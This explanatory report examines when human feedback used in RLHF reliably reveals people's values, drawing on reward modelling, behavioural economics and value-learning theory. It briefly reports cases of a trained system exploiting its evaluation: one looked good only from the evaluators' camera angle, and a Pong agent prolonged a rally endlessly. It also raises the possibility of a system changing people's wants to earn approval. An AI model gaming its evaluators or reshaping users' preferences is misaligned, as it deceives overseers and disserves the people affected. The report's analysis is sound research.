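# When is human feedback reliable about what people value?

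## What is human feedback, and what could it be reliable about?

Human feedback, in artificial intelligence, is any signal from a person that teaches a system what to aim at. Someone might choose the better of two chatbot answers, mark an essay out of ten, move a robot's arm by hand, or demonstrate a task. Developers use these signals when nobody can write the aim down as a formula. For example, no one has a definition of a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen that a computer could apply.

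The usual way to use these signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into chat assistants. RLHF assumes that what people pick, mark or correct reveals what they value. Explaining where that assumption can fail requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can.

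### Rewards, returns and two "value functions"

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup from the living room to the kitchen. Its wheels are dirty, and a rug lies on the direct route. Each step subtracts 1 point because the owner has to wait, staining the rug subtracts 4, and delivering the cup adds 10. These numbers form a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. The direct route takes four steps and stains the rug, so its rewards add up to 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Going round the rug takes six steps and leaves it clean, so its rewards add up to 10 − 6 = 4. This total is called the return. (Many systems also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, but that makes no difference here.) The robot's rule for choosing its steps is its policy, and going round the rug is the better of these two policies because its return is higher.

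The robot also needs a way to judge how good its current position is. One step from the kitchen, it can expect to lose 1 point and gain 10, for a total of 9. This total is the position's anticipated value, the total reward to expect from there onward under a given policy. A step's reward often differs from the anticipated value. For example, the robot's first step has a reward of −1, but it begins a route with a total reward of 4.

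Reinforcement learning textbooks call anticipated value the "value function", but in discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, a value is something a person cares about. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers in the field use the word in both senses and don't always specify which. In the story of the cup, the owner's dislike of stains is a value in the everyday sense, while the 9 points at the kitchen door are a forecast. This report uses "anticipated value" for the forecast and "reference human value function", or "the reference", for the scoring of outcomes that feedback is supposed to reveal. An error in feedback is a departure from the reference. The reference is known in the story because it is stipulated there, but for real people, philosophers and engineers disagree even about what it consists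 of.

### The kinds of feedback

An evaluator is a person who gives feedback, which can take many forms. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) distinguish instructive feedback about what a system should do, such as demonstrations and corrections, from evaluative feedback about how well it is doing, such as comparisons and use of the off switch.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour of the system. When the owner switches the robot off, the options are to press the button, which stands for what the robot had done so far followed by doing nothing, or to leave it alone, which stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The press is therefore a comparison between two behaviours, and the robot can infer from it that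 its plan was worse than standing still. The table gives the paper's reading of the main kinds of feedback, with ratings added from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

| Feedback | What the evaluator does | The inference about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks one of two behaviours | The chosen behaviour has the higher return |
| Rating | Gives one behaviour a number | Its return is about that high on the evaluator's scale |
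| Approval or disapproval | Marks one behaviour good or bad | It was better, or worse, than what the evaluator expected |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | No other possible behaviour has a higher return |
| Correction | Pushes a moving robot off its path | The new path beats those that other pushes would have produced |
| Switching off | Stops the system | Halting beats what the system was about to do |
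| Language | Describes the behaviour wanted | Behaviours that fit the words are better than those that fit other words |
| State of the world | Lines up the shoes by the door | The result was worth the effort |

Evaluators see all the options only when they are asked to compare them. With other kinds of feedback, the learning system has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. For example, if an owner stops a robot because the telephone is ringing, the system might wrongly infer that the owner was worried about the rug.

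A demonstration can rule out many reward functions at once, but the evaluator has to be good at the task. A comparison only requires the evaluator to recognise the better result, but each answer gives little information. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rating of a single behaviour has no fixed baseline, so the evaluator has to stay consistent from one rating to the next, even though ratings seem more informative than comparisons. Comparisons became the standard choice largely for this reason.

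### Compare, fit, train

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a score. A person could not give all the rewards, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers trained a second neural network to predict what a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the rewards.

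The loop has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from this behaviour. An evaluator who has read a one- or two-sentence description of the task says which clip is better, or calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
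3. The reward network adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far. Its output is the learned reward, which feeds back into the first part.

The evaluators, mostly contractors, spent three to five seconds on an average pair. On the simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the systems learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers only had to recognize a good backflip, although nobody had a reward function for one or could have steered the robot through it by hand.

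The procedure for language models is much the same. In Lambert's description, two answers to the same prompt replace the two clips, and the reward network is a language model modified to output a single number for each answer.

### From choices to numbers

A comparison says which clip is better and leaves open by how much. To get numbers out of choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two behaviours, then

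P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other in the same way. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 points to every behaviour's reward would not change the predictions.

In the story of the cup, the way round is worth 4 and the direct route 2. With a gap of 2, about 88% of evaluators should prefer the way round. If a stain took off only 2.2 points, the direct route would be worth 3.8, the gap would shrink to 0.2, and the share would fall to about 55%. Training runs this calculation backwards, looking for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If 88% of evaluators chose the way round, the best-fitting gap is about 2. Disagreement is useful because it indicates the size of the gap,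 whereas an evaluator who never erred would reveal only which route was better.

One way to derive the formula is to assume that the evaluator perceives each option's value with some random error and picks the option that seems better. Many versions add a rationality coefficient that multiplies the gap in value between the options. At zero the evaluator chooses at random, and at very high values the evaluator always picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues defend the formula mathematically on the grounds that, among all the ways a person might choose while getting, on average, within some margin of the best option, it assumes the least. This is a reason to use the formula when one knows nothing else about the errors, but it is not evidence that people err in this way. The model is still in use, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies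 it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

The formula assumes that errors become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, it predicts one mistake in about 22,000 judgements. But Christiano and colleagues thought their own evaluators made mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so under this assumption no option can win more than 95% of the time.

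The formula also treats every error as noise, which averages out over many judgements. Suppose 1,000 evaluators compare the two routes whose gap is 0.2, and each errs independently. The majority will pick the better route more than 99 times in 100, although each evaluator alone does little better than chance. Bias is error that does not average out. Suppose the stain lowers the direct route's value by 4, as it did originally, but does not show in the video the evaluators watch. The direct route now looks as if it were worth 6, against 4 for the way round, and the formula predicts that 88% of evaluators will choose the route that ruins the rug. Another thousand evaluators watching the same video would only make the wrong answer look more certain, and the fitted reward would be higher for crossing the rug than for going round it.

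Lindner and El-Assady consider it plainly false that feedback is noisy but unbiased. They argue that feedback varies with the person and the setting, and shifts as the evaluator and the system adapt to each other. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, so it doesn't measure how large the biases are. But the arithmetic in the hidden stain example shows why even a modest bias is more worrying than a lot of noise, because collecting more data reduces only the noise.

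### Three things "reliable" can mean

People who call feedback reliable may mean any of three things. The first is agreement, which means that evaluators give the same answers as each other and repeat their own answers when asked again. The second is accuracy, which means that their judgements match the reference. The third is fitness for training, which means that a system trained on the judgements ends up doing what the reference ranks highly. Agreement is by far the easiest to measure because it requires no knowledge of the reference.

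Evaluators can agree without being accurate, as the hidden stain shows. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a real case in which a system learned behaviour that looked good only from the evaluators' camera angle. Everyone who judges from the same camera is liable to make the same mistake.

Feedback can still be useful when agreement is low. At a gap of 0.2, two randomly chosen evaluators will give the same answer only about half the time, but the majority of a large group will almost always be right.

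Accurate judgements can still produce a badly behaved system. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with a computer program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. In one variant, they collected all of the program's judgements at the start of training. On Pong, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward network had learned only part of what the score rewards from the early clips. As the player improved, it reached situations that those clips did not cover, and it kept maximising the part that the network had learned. The researchers concluded that evaluators need to keep judging while the system learns.

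Feedback that departs from the reference can also train a better system. In the same experiments, evaluators for a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The robot they trained earned more of the task's true reward than the one trained by the error-free program. Human feedback also trained the better system in the driving game Enduro, where evaluators tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even before the game would have awarded a point. The researchers attribute these results to evaluators in effect giving partial credit, which made the task easier to learn. Each human result comes from a single training run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

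## What is the human value function that feedback is judged against?

Researchers can check an evaluator's judgements about a game against the game's score, but there is no such score for what people value. Anyone who says that feedback was wrong has to choose a standard for what would have been right, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several. Most of these standards give the same answer in the case of the owner who could not see the stain on the rug, but they give different answers in other ordinary cases.

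Suppose Nadia is lying awake at one in the morning, and a video app offers her a clip about baking bread and a clip clearly captioned as a fatal car crash. She taps the crash clip, watches it to the end and sleeps badly. In the morning she wishes she hadn't watched it. A month later she notices that she has been driving more slowly, and is glad she did watch it. The app has recorded one comparison, in which she chose the crash clip over the baking clip.

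| Reference | What counts as an error | Nadia's tap |
|---|---|---|
| What she actually chooses | Nothing | Accurate |
| What she would choose with full information and no lapses | A choice that comes from ignorance, inattention or weak self-control | Mistaken, if she would have resisted when rested |
| What she would endorse after long reflection | A choice that her reflective self would reject | Unknown |
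| Her own later verdict | A choice that she comes to regret | Mistaken the next morning, accurate a month later |
| A stand-in that researchers pick | Any departure from the stand-in's scores | Accurate if the score is minutes watched, mistaken if it is hours slept |

### Choices, with and without mistakes

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, acknowledges that this has been very useful because it lets economists model behaviour without knowing people's reasons. But if feedback is judged against preferences defined this way, every choice is correct by definition. If Nadia watches crash clips at one in the morning and regrets it at breakfast, an app using this standard would keep showing her the clips and ignore her regret.

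It would also leave no room for a system to do better than the people it learns from. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a much larger aim, which is for a system to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function would score whole histories of the world, and it would capture what people care about well enough for the system to make the world better for them than they could themselves. Imitation could at best match people, so to surpass them the system has to separate what they were trying to achieve from what they did by mistake.

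Sotala doubts that choices amount to values. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but his choices show only the first desire. In an experiment Sotala cites, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five anyway, though they presumably didn't prefer having two. Research on the brain also separates wanting something from liking it, and some interventions suppress one without the other. Nadia's tap looks like a case of wanting without liking.

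Sotala proposes that human values are concepts people form from situations in which they were rewarded, and that these concepts carry a good or bad feeling that guides later decisions. The feeling serves as the brain's estimate of expected value. If he is right, the two meanings of "value function" are distinct but connected, because people come to value for its own sake what used to predict a reward. He gives liking more weight than wanting because liking seems closer to what matters to people, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

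A more common fix is to count the choices people would make if nothing went wrong. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better decisions, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach is attractive because it keeps people's own judgement as the standard, even though their choices can fall short of it.

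This sometimes works well. Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for exactly the same energy supply have made a mistake, because the suppliers can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks. The stained rug is similar, since the owner would have chosen differently after seeing the stain. But Nadia knew what was in the clip. To call her tap an error, we have to say that being tired at one in the morning weakened her self-control, and that what she wanted when rested should count for more.

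### Reflection, hindsight and stand-ins

Facts and willpower may not be enough to settle what a person values, because her values can conflict. A juror who believes that similar crimes deserve similar sentences might realise that she has been harsher on defendants with tattoos. She then has to decide whether to give up the principle or the harshness. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is whatever an improved version of that person would want after learning the facts, imagining them vividly and working through such conflicts.

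In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim at people's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Under this proposal, everyone alive today could be wrong about something important. No survey can measure this standard, because nobody has yet done the reflection it requires.

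A person's own later verdict is easier to collect, since the app could ask Nadia at breakfast. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which leaves open whether people judge before or after the nudge. The table shows that this timing can reverse the answer. Hindsight also has its own bias, because a choice can change the person who later judges it. Someone who moves from Leeds to Lisbon may come to love it and be glad she went, though she would have been just as glad if she had stayed. A system that can change what people want could therefore earn good verdicts without having served their earlier wishes.

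Researchers who need to count errors exactly avoid these problems by choosing a reference whose scores they can look up. Christiano and colleagues did this when they replaced the human evaluator with a program that read the game's score. Another common stand-in is a "gold" reward model, a learned reward that researchers treat as the truth. They use it to label the training data for other reward models, then check how far a system trained on those models has drifted from the gold model.

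A stand-in for the human value function lets researchers measure how much a learning method loses between the feedback and the trained system, but not whether the feedback was right to begin with. If the people who trained the gold model never saw the stains on the rug, the standard includes their mistake.

### Preferences that depend on how one asks

Apart from actual choices and the stand-ins, all these references assume that the person already has a preference to report. But much evidence suggests that people often form their preferences while answering, partly from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

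In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in a second group a mug and asked what prices they would sell it back for. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that losing something weighs more on people than gaining it.

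Read and van Leeuwen found a similar effect with snacks. They let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later, at a fixed time of day. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch.

Being handed a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it twice as much. But Infante and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The snack experiment also doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

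Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, caught himself in a subtler inconsistency. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later rewrote them as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
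| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so they give no reason to choose either. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. By Savage's own axioms, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 should therefore prefer Gamble 3, and anyone who prefers Gamble 2 should prefer Gamble 4. But the axioms are consistent with either pattern. Savage thought that a person in this position has to decide by reflection, and that deduction would help little.

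These experiments make it risky to assume that an evaluator who gives two different answers has a true preference that one of the answers misreported. But they concern mugs, snacks and imaginary lotteries, and they don't show that people have no stable values. A student who would value the mug at anything from $3 to $7 still prefers it to a broken one.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists have responded to such findings by trying to work out what a person would have preferred without the distortions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent always knows what it wants, but tiredness, forgetfulness and the placement of cake at the front of a counter can lead the person to choose something else. Economists who purify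 preferences try to discover what the inner agent wants, but Infante and colleagues doubt that such an agent exists.

Their main argument concerns Joe, who chooses cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of Joe's feelings but is as intelligent as Einstein, remembers everything ever published and has Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake will affect his health and how much he will enjoy it. Sound reasoning requires him to choose the same food in either arrangement only if it can determine from these facts how much pleasure is worth how much health. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that it can. If it can't, SuperReasoner can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front, just as Joe does, without making an error.

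If a truly rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make one up wherever he had none. Joe's planner would have no way to find out what that preference was, and little reason to call it Joe's.

Psychology does not support the idea of an inner rational agent either. Kahneman popularised a division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues argue against treating System 2 as the rational agent, because the reflective processes evolved later and mostly assist the automatic ones. There is no obvious reason to expect the reflective processes to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences on their own.

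Nadia has the same problem. A rested Nadia who knew everything about the clip would know that it makes her lose an hour's sleep and makes her a safer driver. But she couldn't work out from those two facts alone how much sleep she should give up to drive more safely.

Defenders of purification have answered in two ways. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that the method needs no inner agent if we treat rationality as structural, meaning roughly that it depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together and not on how the person reasons. This avoids the strange psychology, but Savage could make his attitudes fit together in either of two ways, so coherence alone does not always pick out one set of purified preferences.

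The other answer is to work with choices alone instead of looking for hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They show that under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle. No other criterion ranks as many options without ever overruling a choice.

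Suppose the app offers Nadia the same two clips at night and in the morning, and she picks the crash at night and the bread in the morning. The criterion then ranks neither clip above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, and in related work they suggest setting aside choices people make when something impairs their ability to take in information or carry out their intentions. If tiredness counts as an impairment, the night-time choice is set aside and the bread ranks higher.

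Somebody still has to decide which conditions are impairments. Drunkenness is fairly easy to classify. Hunger is much harder, because the hungry worker may overrate the Mars bar, but the worker who has just had lunch may have forgotten what hunger is like. The approach leaves options unranked where the remaining choices conflict, so it does not hide this kind of difficulty. Economists still disagree about whether that is enough. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticisms.

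### Which idealised self?

Ideal-adviser theories seem to avoid some of these problems because they require more than removing errors. The improved Nadia thinks the matter through and reaches a view. But a person can be improved in many ways, which may not all lead to the same view.

If a program's goal is written in a file, anyone can give the program more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Nadia, like other people, instead has a mix of habits, feelings and principles that reflection is supposed to make coherent. On an ideal-adviser theory, her values are whatever that reflection finally produces, so nobody can tell good reflection from bad by checking whether it preserved her values.

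Suppose a year in a monastery convinces almost everyone who tries it that ambition is a waste of life. Nadia is ambitious, and she knows the year would convince her too, though the monks tell no lies and use no drugs. Afterwards she would say the year had opened her eyes, but today she might say it would wear her down. Anyone who defines her values as what her idealised self would value has to decide whether that self has spent the year there, and the decision may determine whether ambition counts as one of her values.

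Requiring full information corrects simple mistakes, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin, but the requirement may not be as neutral as it looks. A being that knew everything would be so unlike Nadia that she might not understand its advice, let alone trust it. Its advice might also depend on the order in which it learned things, just as a person's first political book can shape how they read the second. Most importantly, if knowing some of the facts doesn't settle how to weigh sleep against safety, knowing the rest may not settle it either.

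Nadia could choose the procedure herself. She might trust calm discussion with friends more than a year of silence, for example. This respects her present outlook, but it exempts her opinions about reflection from the scrutiny that all her other opinions undergo, and she may have conflicting opinions about reflection too. Using the procedure that her idealised self would choose does not help, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Her approval after going through a procedure is not enough to justify it either, because she would also approve of successful brainwashing afterwards.

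Any stopping point also looks arbitrary. If a panel of a hundred copies of Nadia deliberates for a century, two hundred copies might have caught a mistake that the panel missed. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related puzzle. Learning a goal means adjusting it by some measure of success, and that measure then looks like the real goal. A chess program can learn to value its queen because it already values winning, but it is much less clear what could teach it to value winning. Petersen thinks a final goal built from a blend of simpler ones might escape the puzzle.

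A defender of idealisation can reply that these problems may not matter much in practice. Most reasonable ways of reflecting may lead to similar conclusions, and even if they don't, they may agree in ruling out a great deal. It is hard to imagine Nadia reflecting sensibly and deciding that she wants to spend her life eating bricks. What she would value on reflection may be clear in some cases even if it has no exact definition, just as some people are plainly tall even though "tall" has no exact boundary.

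When reasonable reflection leads to different conclusions, Nadia has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to, and no fact about them determines the choice. Some feedback may therefore settle a question that was open until the evaluator answered it. Such an answer is not a measurement, so it cannot be accurate or inaccurate the way a thermometer reading can.

### Learning values without a true answer

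Charlie Steiner applies these doubts to AI in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what one wants once one optimises for it. Writers on AI usually apply the law to a system that has learned an imperfect copy of a person's true values, and whose behaviour departs further from those values the harder it pursues the copy. In the closing essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner denies that there are true values for the copy to match. Humans are physical systems, and one has to choose a model of a person before one can infer what that person prefers.

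Suppose Nadia has tapped crash clips most nights for a year. In one model of her behaviour, she enjoys them and her complaints at breakfast are insincere. In another, she wants to sleep but gives in to a bad habit when she is tired. In a third, she wants different things at different hours, and neither her taps at night nor her complaints in the morning are mistakes. All three models could predict her taps equally well, and a theorem about reward learning shows that it is never possible to identify a person's values from behaviour alone.

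Steiner's claim is stronger than the theorem, because he thinks that several models might be consistent with even the exact state of her brain. In his view, they can all be acceptable descriptions of her, rather than competing guesses at a single right one.

Steiner would therefore compare sets of inferred values with each other. If an action is bad according to every reasonable model of Nadia's values, then it is bad by any standard available. He expects the models to differ most in situations far from ordinary life, where the idea of a person's preferences starts to lose its meaning. A system should be cautious about creating such situations.

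The system should also learn how people want to be modelled. If Nadia says that her taps after midnight shouldn't count, the system has a reason to prefer a model that ignores them. The procedure is circular, since the system must already have a model of Nadia to understand her request. Steiner accepts this circularity and lists how to elicit such wishes among the unsolved problems.

He also grants that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law don't require any of this. In those examples, people were wrong about what their measure would lead to, and speaking of their true values does no harm.

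In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author defended a more traditional picture. He argued that inconsistent choices do not rule out a utility function, because one could in principle rank every possible course of action, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. A reader objected that the word "best" hides the difficulty, since he would have to make hard judgement calls throughout the ranking and could not describe the standard by which he might be getting them wrong. The author agreed that "best" was normative but maintained that some best way of making those calls exists. This is his main disagreement with Steiner, and no amount of feedback could settle it.

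The same discussion shows why the reference must specify when in a person's life their values are taken. In the essay's thought experiment, researchers can put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of the life that led up to it, and watch what the person does. Another reader pointed out that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. The author suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. The reader then proposed that a system should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn their values only from lives like that. In effect, this proposal treats what people say about how they want to live as reliable, and anything else they do as possibly a mistake. The reader admitted that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

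Doubts about whether people have true values do not remove worries about AI. Someone who wants to show that a learned reward can lead to disaster may assume, for the sake of argument, that true values exist and that the reward comes close to them. If the system still does harm in this favourable case, denying that true values exist does not make it safe. Steiner accepts that systems which learn values can behave very badly, but he is more hopeful about the task, because matching any reasonable interpretation of a person's values is much easier than matching one exact set. The task can be easier and the danger still real, because the disasters that worry people most are bad under every reasonable interpretation.

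Another reply starts from the word "human" in "human values". If nobody would endorse an action, even after careful deliberation in good conditions, it is hard to see how the action could accord with human values. On this view, people are by definition the source of information about their values, even if a tired or misinformed person often reports them wrongly. That seems right, and it explains why a system cannot dispense with human judgement altogether, but it doesn't identify which of a person's judgements counts. Nadia may approve of a clip but disapprove of her own approval, or endorse a procedure that overrules her answers.

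### What a claim of reliability has to specify

Feedback can only be reliable relative to someone's values, and these need not be the evaluator's. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues worked from a description written by the researchers, so their feedback should be judged against the researchers' aim. A contractor who disliked backflips would have been wrong to mark them down. If the feedback is supposed to reveal the values of a whole population, someone also has to decide how to weigh one person's strong dislike against another's mild pleasure. Ratings alone cannot settle this, because people use the scale differently.

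The claim must also specify a time and how much reflection comes first. Suppose the app shows Nadia the same hundred pairs of clips late at night, the next morning, and a month later, when she has watched every clip. Her late-night choices match her morning choices in 60 pairs and her choices a month later in 75. Her late-night taps are then 100% accurate about what she chose at the time, 60% accurate about what she would choose after a night's sleep, and 75% accurate about what she would choose after watching the clips. All three figures describe the same taps, and more data would not show that one of them was the real accuracy.

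The app could measure each of these figures, but nobody can measure how well the taps match what Nadia would endorse after a century of reflection. Anyone who adopts that reference has to argue that a shorter process, such as an hour's discussion with a friend, would probably lead her to similar judgments.

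## Can a person's values be recovered from feedback even in principle?

Suppose Nadia has settled values, leaving aside which version of her has the final say, and the video app can predict exactly what she would do in any situation. Even then, nobody could work out her values from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by dividing a person into a reward function, which contains what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her skills, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

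### Four readings of the same taps

Suppose Nadia always taps the crash clip at night and the baking clip in the morning. The table gives four explanations, with numbers for how much she values each clip.

| Reading | At night: crash, baking | In the morning: crash, baking | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values made to fit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | She always takes what she values more |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | She always takes what she values less |
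| No values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | She taps the crash at night and the baking in the morning, whatever their value |
| Weak when tired | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | She takes what she values more when rested, and the more lurid clip when tired |

Most of her friends would say she is weak when tired. All four readings predict exactly the same taps, but they imply very different things about what the app should do. If her values are whatever fits her taps, she never makes a mistake, and the app can do no better than copy her choices. If she is anti-rational, every tap is the worst one available, and the app should show her the other clip. If she has no values, it doesn't matter what the app does. The app has a reason to offer her baking at night only if her friends are right.

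The trick works for any reward function someone proposes for Nadia, because there is always a planner that ignores it and does exactly what she does. Her behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards that shows how badly a system trying to serve her could do. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function that fits all the evidence and makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

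Watching Nadia in more situations does not help. It can remove other kinds of ambiguity when a person chooses perfectly, but these four readings can all be extended to predict the same behavior in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her complaint at breakfast is also behavior we have to interpret, and if she were anti-rational she would say whatever served her values worst.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

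Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. That preference doesn't help here, although Armstrong and Mindermann expected it to, as it does with many similar puzzles. They measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nadia's behaviour is a million bits long. For any reading that fits her behaviour, running the planner on the values also reproduces it, so no reading can be much shorter than a million bits. The three odd readings are barely longer than that. For example, one can make her values fit by taking the program for her behaviour and adding a line that gives 1 point to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational reading also needs two minus signs.

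The friends' reading probably has to contain more, such as how strongly tiredness affects her at each hour and with each kind of clip. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. Correcting for this bias would require measuring it for each person and product, and explaining why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. The people to whom Slovic and Tversky presented Allais's gambles disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

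It is only a conjecture that the sensible reading is longer, and someone might yet find a compact theory of human error. Even with such a theory, simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from its exact opposite. If we start from the friends' reading, reverse all of Nadia's values, and reverse her planner so that it treats good as bad, the two reversals cancel out. Her taps stay the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. This result is proven, though the proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations like a minus sign are short. One could design a language in which the friends' reading is a single character, but the designer would already have to know that this reading was right.

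Narrowing the choice therefore takes assumptions as well as observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he holds it. Both aims explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

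Most people would settle the question by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. This works only because they assume she plays sensibly. Looking inside her head might also help, but only if someone could tell which part of her brain represents her chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

The theorem does not show that values are unknowable. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. RLHF makes such an assumption when it treats choices as mostly right, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Feedback can show that the formula predicts people's choices badly. But a good fit would not prove that the inferred values are correct, because the opposite values with an opposite planner would fit just as well.

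### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Even if we assume the right error model, the rule that connects a person's values to her feedback, some reward functions may still be impossible to tell apart. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far each kind of feedback makes reward functions identifiable.

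A robot learns the least about a person's values from flawless demonstrations. In the story of the cup, going round the rug is best whenever the penalty for a stain is more than 2 points. An owner who always takes the best route would go round whether the penalty was 4 points or 400, so the robot could not tell which it was.

Noisy demonstrations reveal more, because an owner who sometimes takes worse routes will take the very bad ones less often. But they leave two things open. One is a bonus that cancels out. Suppose the robot gets 3 extra points for entering the hallway and loses 3 for leaving it. Every trip to the kitchen has the same total as before, so the bonus changes neither the owner's behaviour nor the best route. Researchers call this potential shaping. In general, it adds the potential of the state the robot enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

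new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ can be any function that assigns each state a number, and γ, the weight on later rewards, is 1 in the cup example.

Demonstrations also leave open how a reward divides between outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose the robot spills some coffee half the time when it crosses a doorstep. The owner might lose 10 points for a spill and nothing for a clean crossing, or the reverse. The average is −5 either way, and demonstrations in this house depend only on the average.

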